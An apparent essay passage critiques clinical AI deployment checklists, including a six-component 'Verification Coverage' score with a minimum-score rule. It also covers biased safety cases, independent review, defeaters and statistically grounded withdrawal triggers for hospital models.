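Many evaluation frameworks for clinical AI already exist. López Medina (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, reviewed 46 and found that only 11.4% fully required validation on independent data with attention to the study's design. Most were meant for research rather than for deciding whether to use a model in a clinic.

Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a model's internals should not be the deciding condition for using it. They propose a checklist called Verification Coverage for deciding whether to use a model, and they want developers and regulators to report it beside accuracy scores. Each of its six components is scored 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not.

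| Component | What it asks | What a "yes" could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | Does real use stay within the authorised use? | One patient in ten falls outside it |
| Verifier Strength | Can someone check the outputs? | The check never looks at the X-ray |
| Monitoring Maturity | Is there a statistically valid plan to detect failures? | The hospital needs two years to collect enough cases |
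| Accountability Clarity | Is a named party responsible? | That party has no staff to investigate |
| Contestability | Can patients get reasons and appeal? | An appeal takes a year |
| Revocation Readiness | Are there set conditions for withdrawal? | The limits are too loose ever to apply |

The overall score is the lowest of the six component scores, so a single 0 blocks deployment. An average would give 0.83 to a model that had five of the components but no monitoring. Konrad and colleagues are right that a good appeals process cannot make up for a lack of monitoring.

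The difficulty is deciding what counts as a yes. When Konrad and colleagues apply the checklist to existing regulatory systems, they rate each component high, medium or low instead of 1 or 0. They rate US medical regulation high on three components, medium on two and low on monitoring. It fails three components if only "high" counts as a yes, and one if "medium" also counts. These ratings describe rules rather than products, but a hospital assessing a product would also have to choose a cut-off.

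The rule also magnifies assessors' mistakes. Suppose a deployment has all six components, and an assessor wrongly marks each as missing 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of wrongly blocking it is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

A model could also pass all six and still perform badly. The kidney network at SickKids flagged every scan, but a hospital could still have given it a named owner, an appeals process and a plan for withdrawal. Konrad and colleagues partly allow for this, since a pass only permits a deployment to be considered. A yes-or-no score can therefore rule out a deployment when something essential is missing. To judge whether the monitoring or the checks are good enough, a hospital needs measurements and limits chosen for the particular use.

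### When the conclusion comes first

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. A long safety case can be worse than none if it stops others from looking for hazards. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe.

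One remedy is independent review. Konrad and colleagues suggest that regulators, accredited auditors or public-interest groups could do this, and should publish disagreements instead of averaging them away. The AI Clinician study's researchers included people who had built the model and people who had written AMLAS. They were open about many limitations, but a reviewer with no stake in the model or AMLAS might have insisted on held-out records and asked about the missing 1,000 decisions. Review is weaker if the maker pays the reviewer or chooses which results to hand over.

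Another remedy is to list defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim even if the evidence for it were accurate. A hospital's plan to replace its scanners, for example, would undermine a claim based on a silent trial done on the old ones. Festor and colleagues list some defeaters beside their hazards, including that the pressure reading they used is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs. Each listed defeater still needs to be addressed. Festor and colleagues could have checked whether their rules counted sensible decisions as hazardous by asking intensive care doctors to review a sample of the flagged decisions without knowing whether a doctor or the model had made them.

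Writers can also commit in advance to conditions for withdrawing the model. Kelly proposes that a "material" fall in performance should lead to retraining, an investigation or possible suspension, and suggests that a hospital could define "material" as a statistically significant rise in calibration error. However, statistical significance depends on the number of patients. If a model's sensitivity was 90%, a fall to about 83% would be significant in a hospital with 50 confirmed cases, while a fall to 89.3% would be enough in one with 5,000.

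A better trigger would specify how large a fall in performance matters, how many cases to check, who decides and how quickly they must act. For example, a hospital could suspend an alarm if its measured sensitivity drops below 87% among 250 confirmed cases. This rule would detect most falls in true sensitivity from 90% to 85%. The hospital would also have to keep enough trained staff to work without the alarm, or managers would be reluctant to switch it off.
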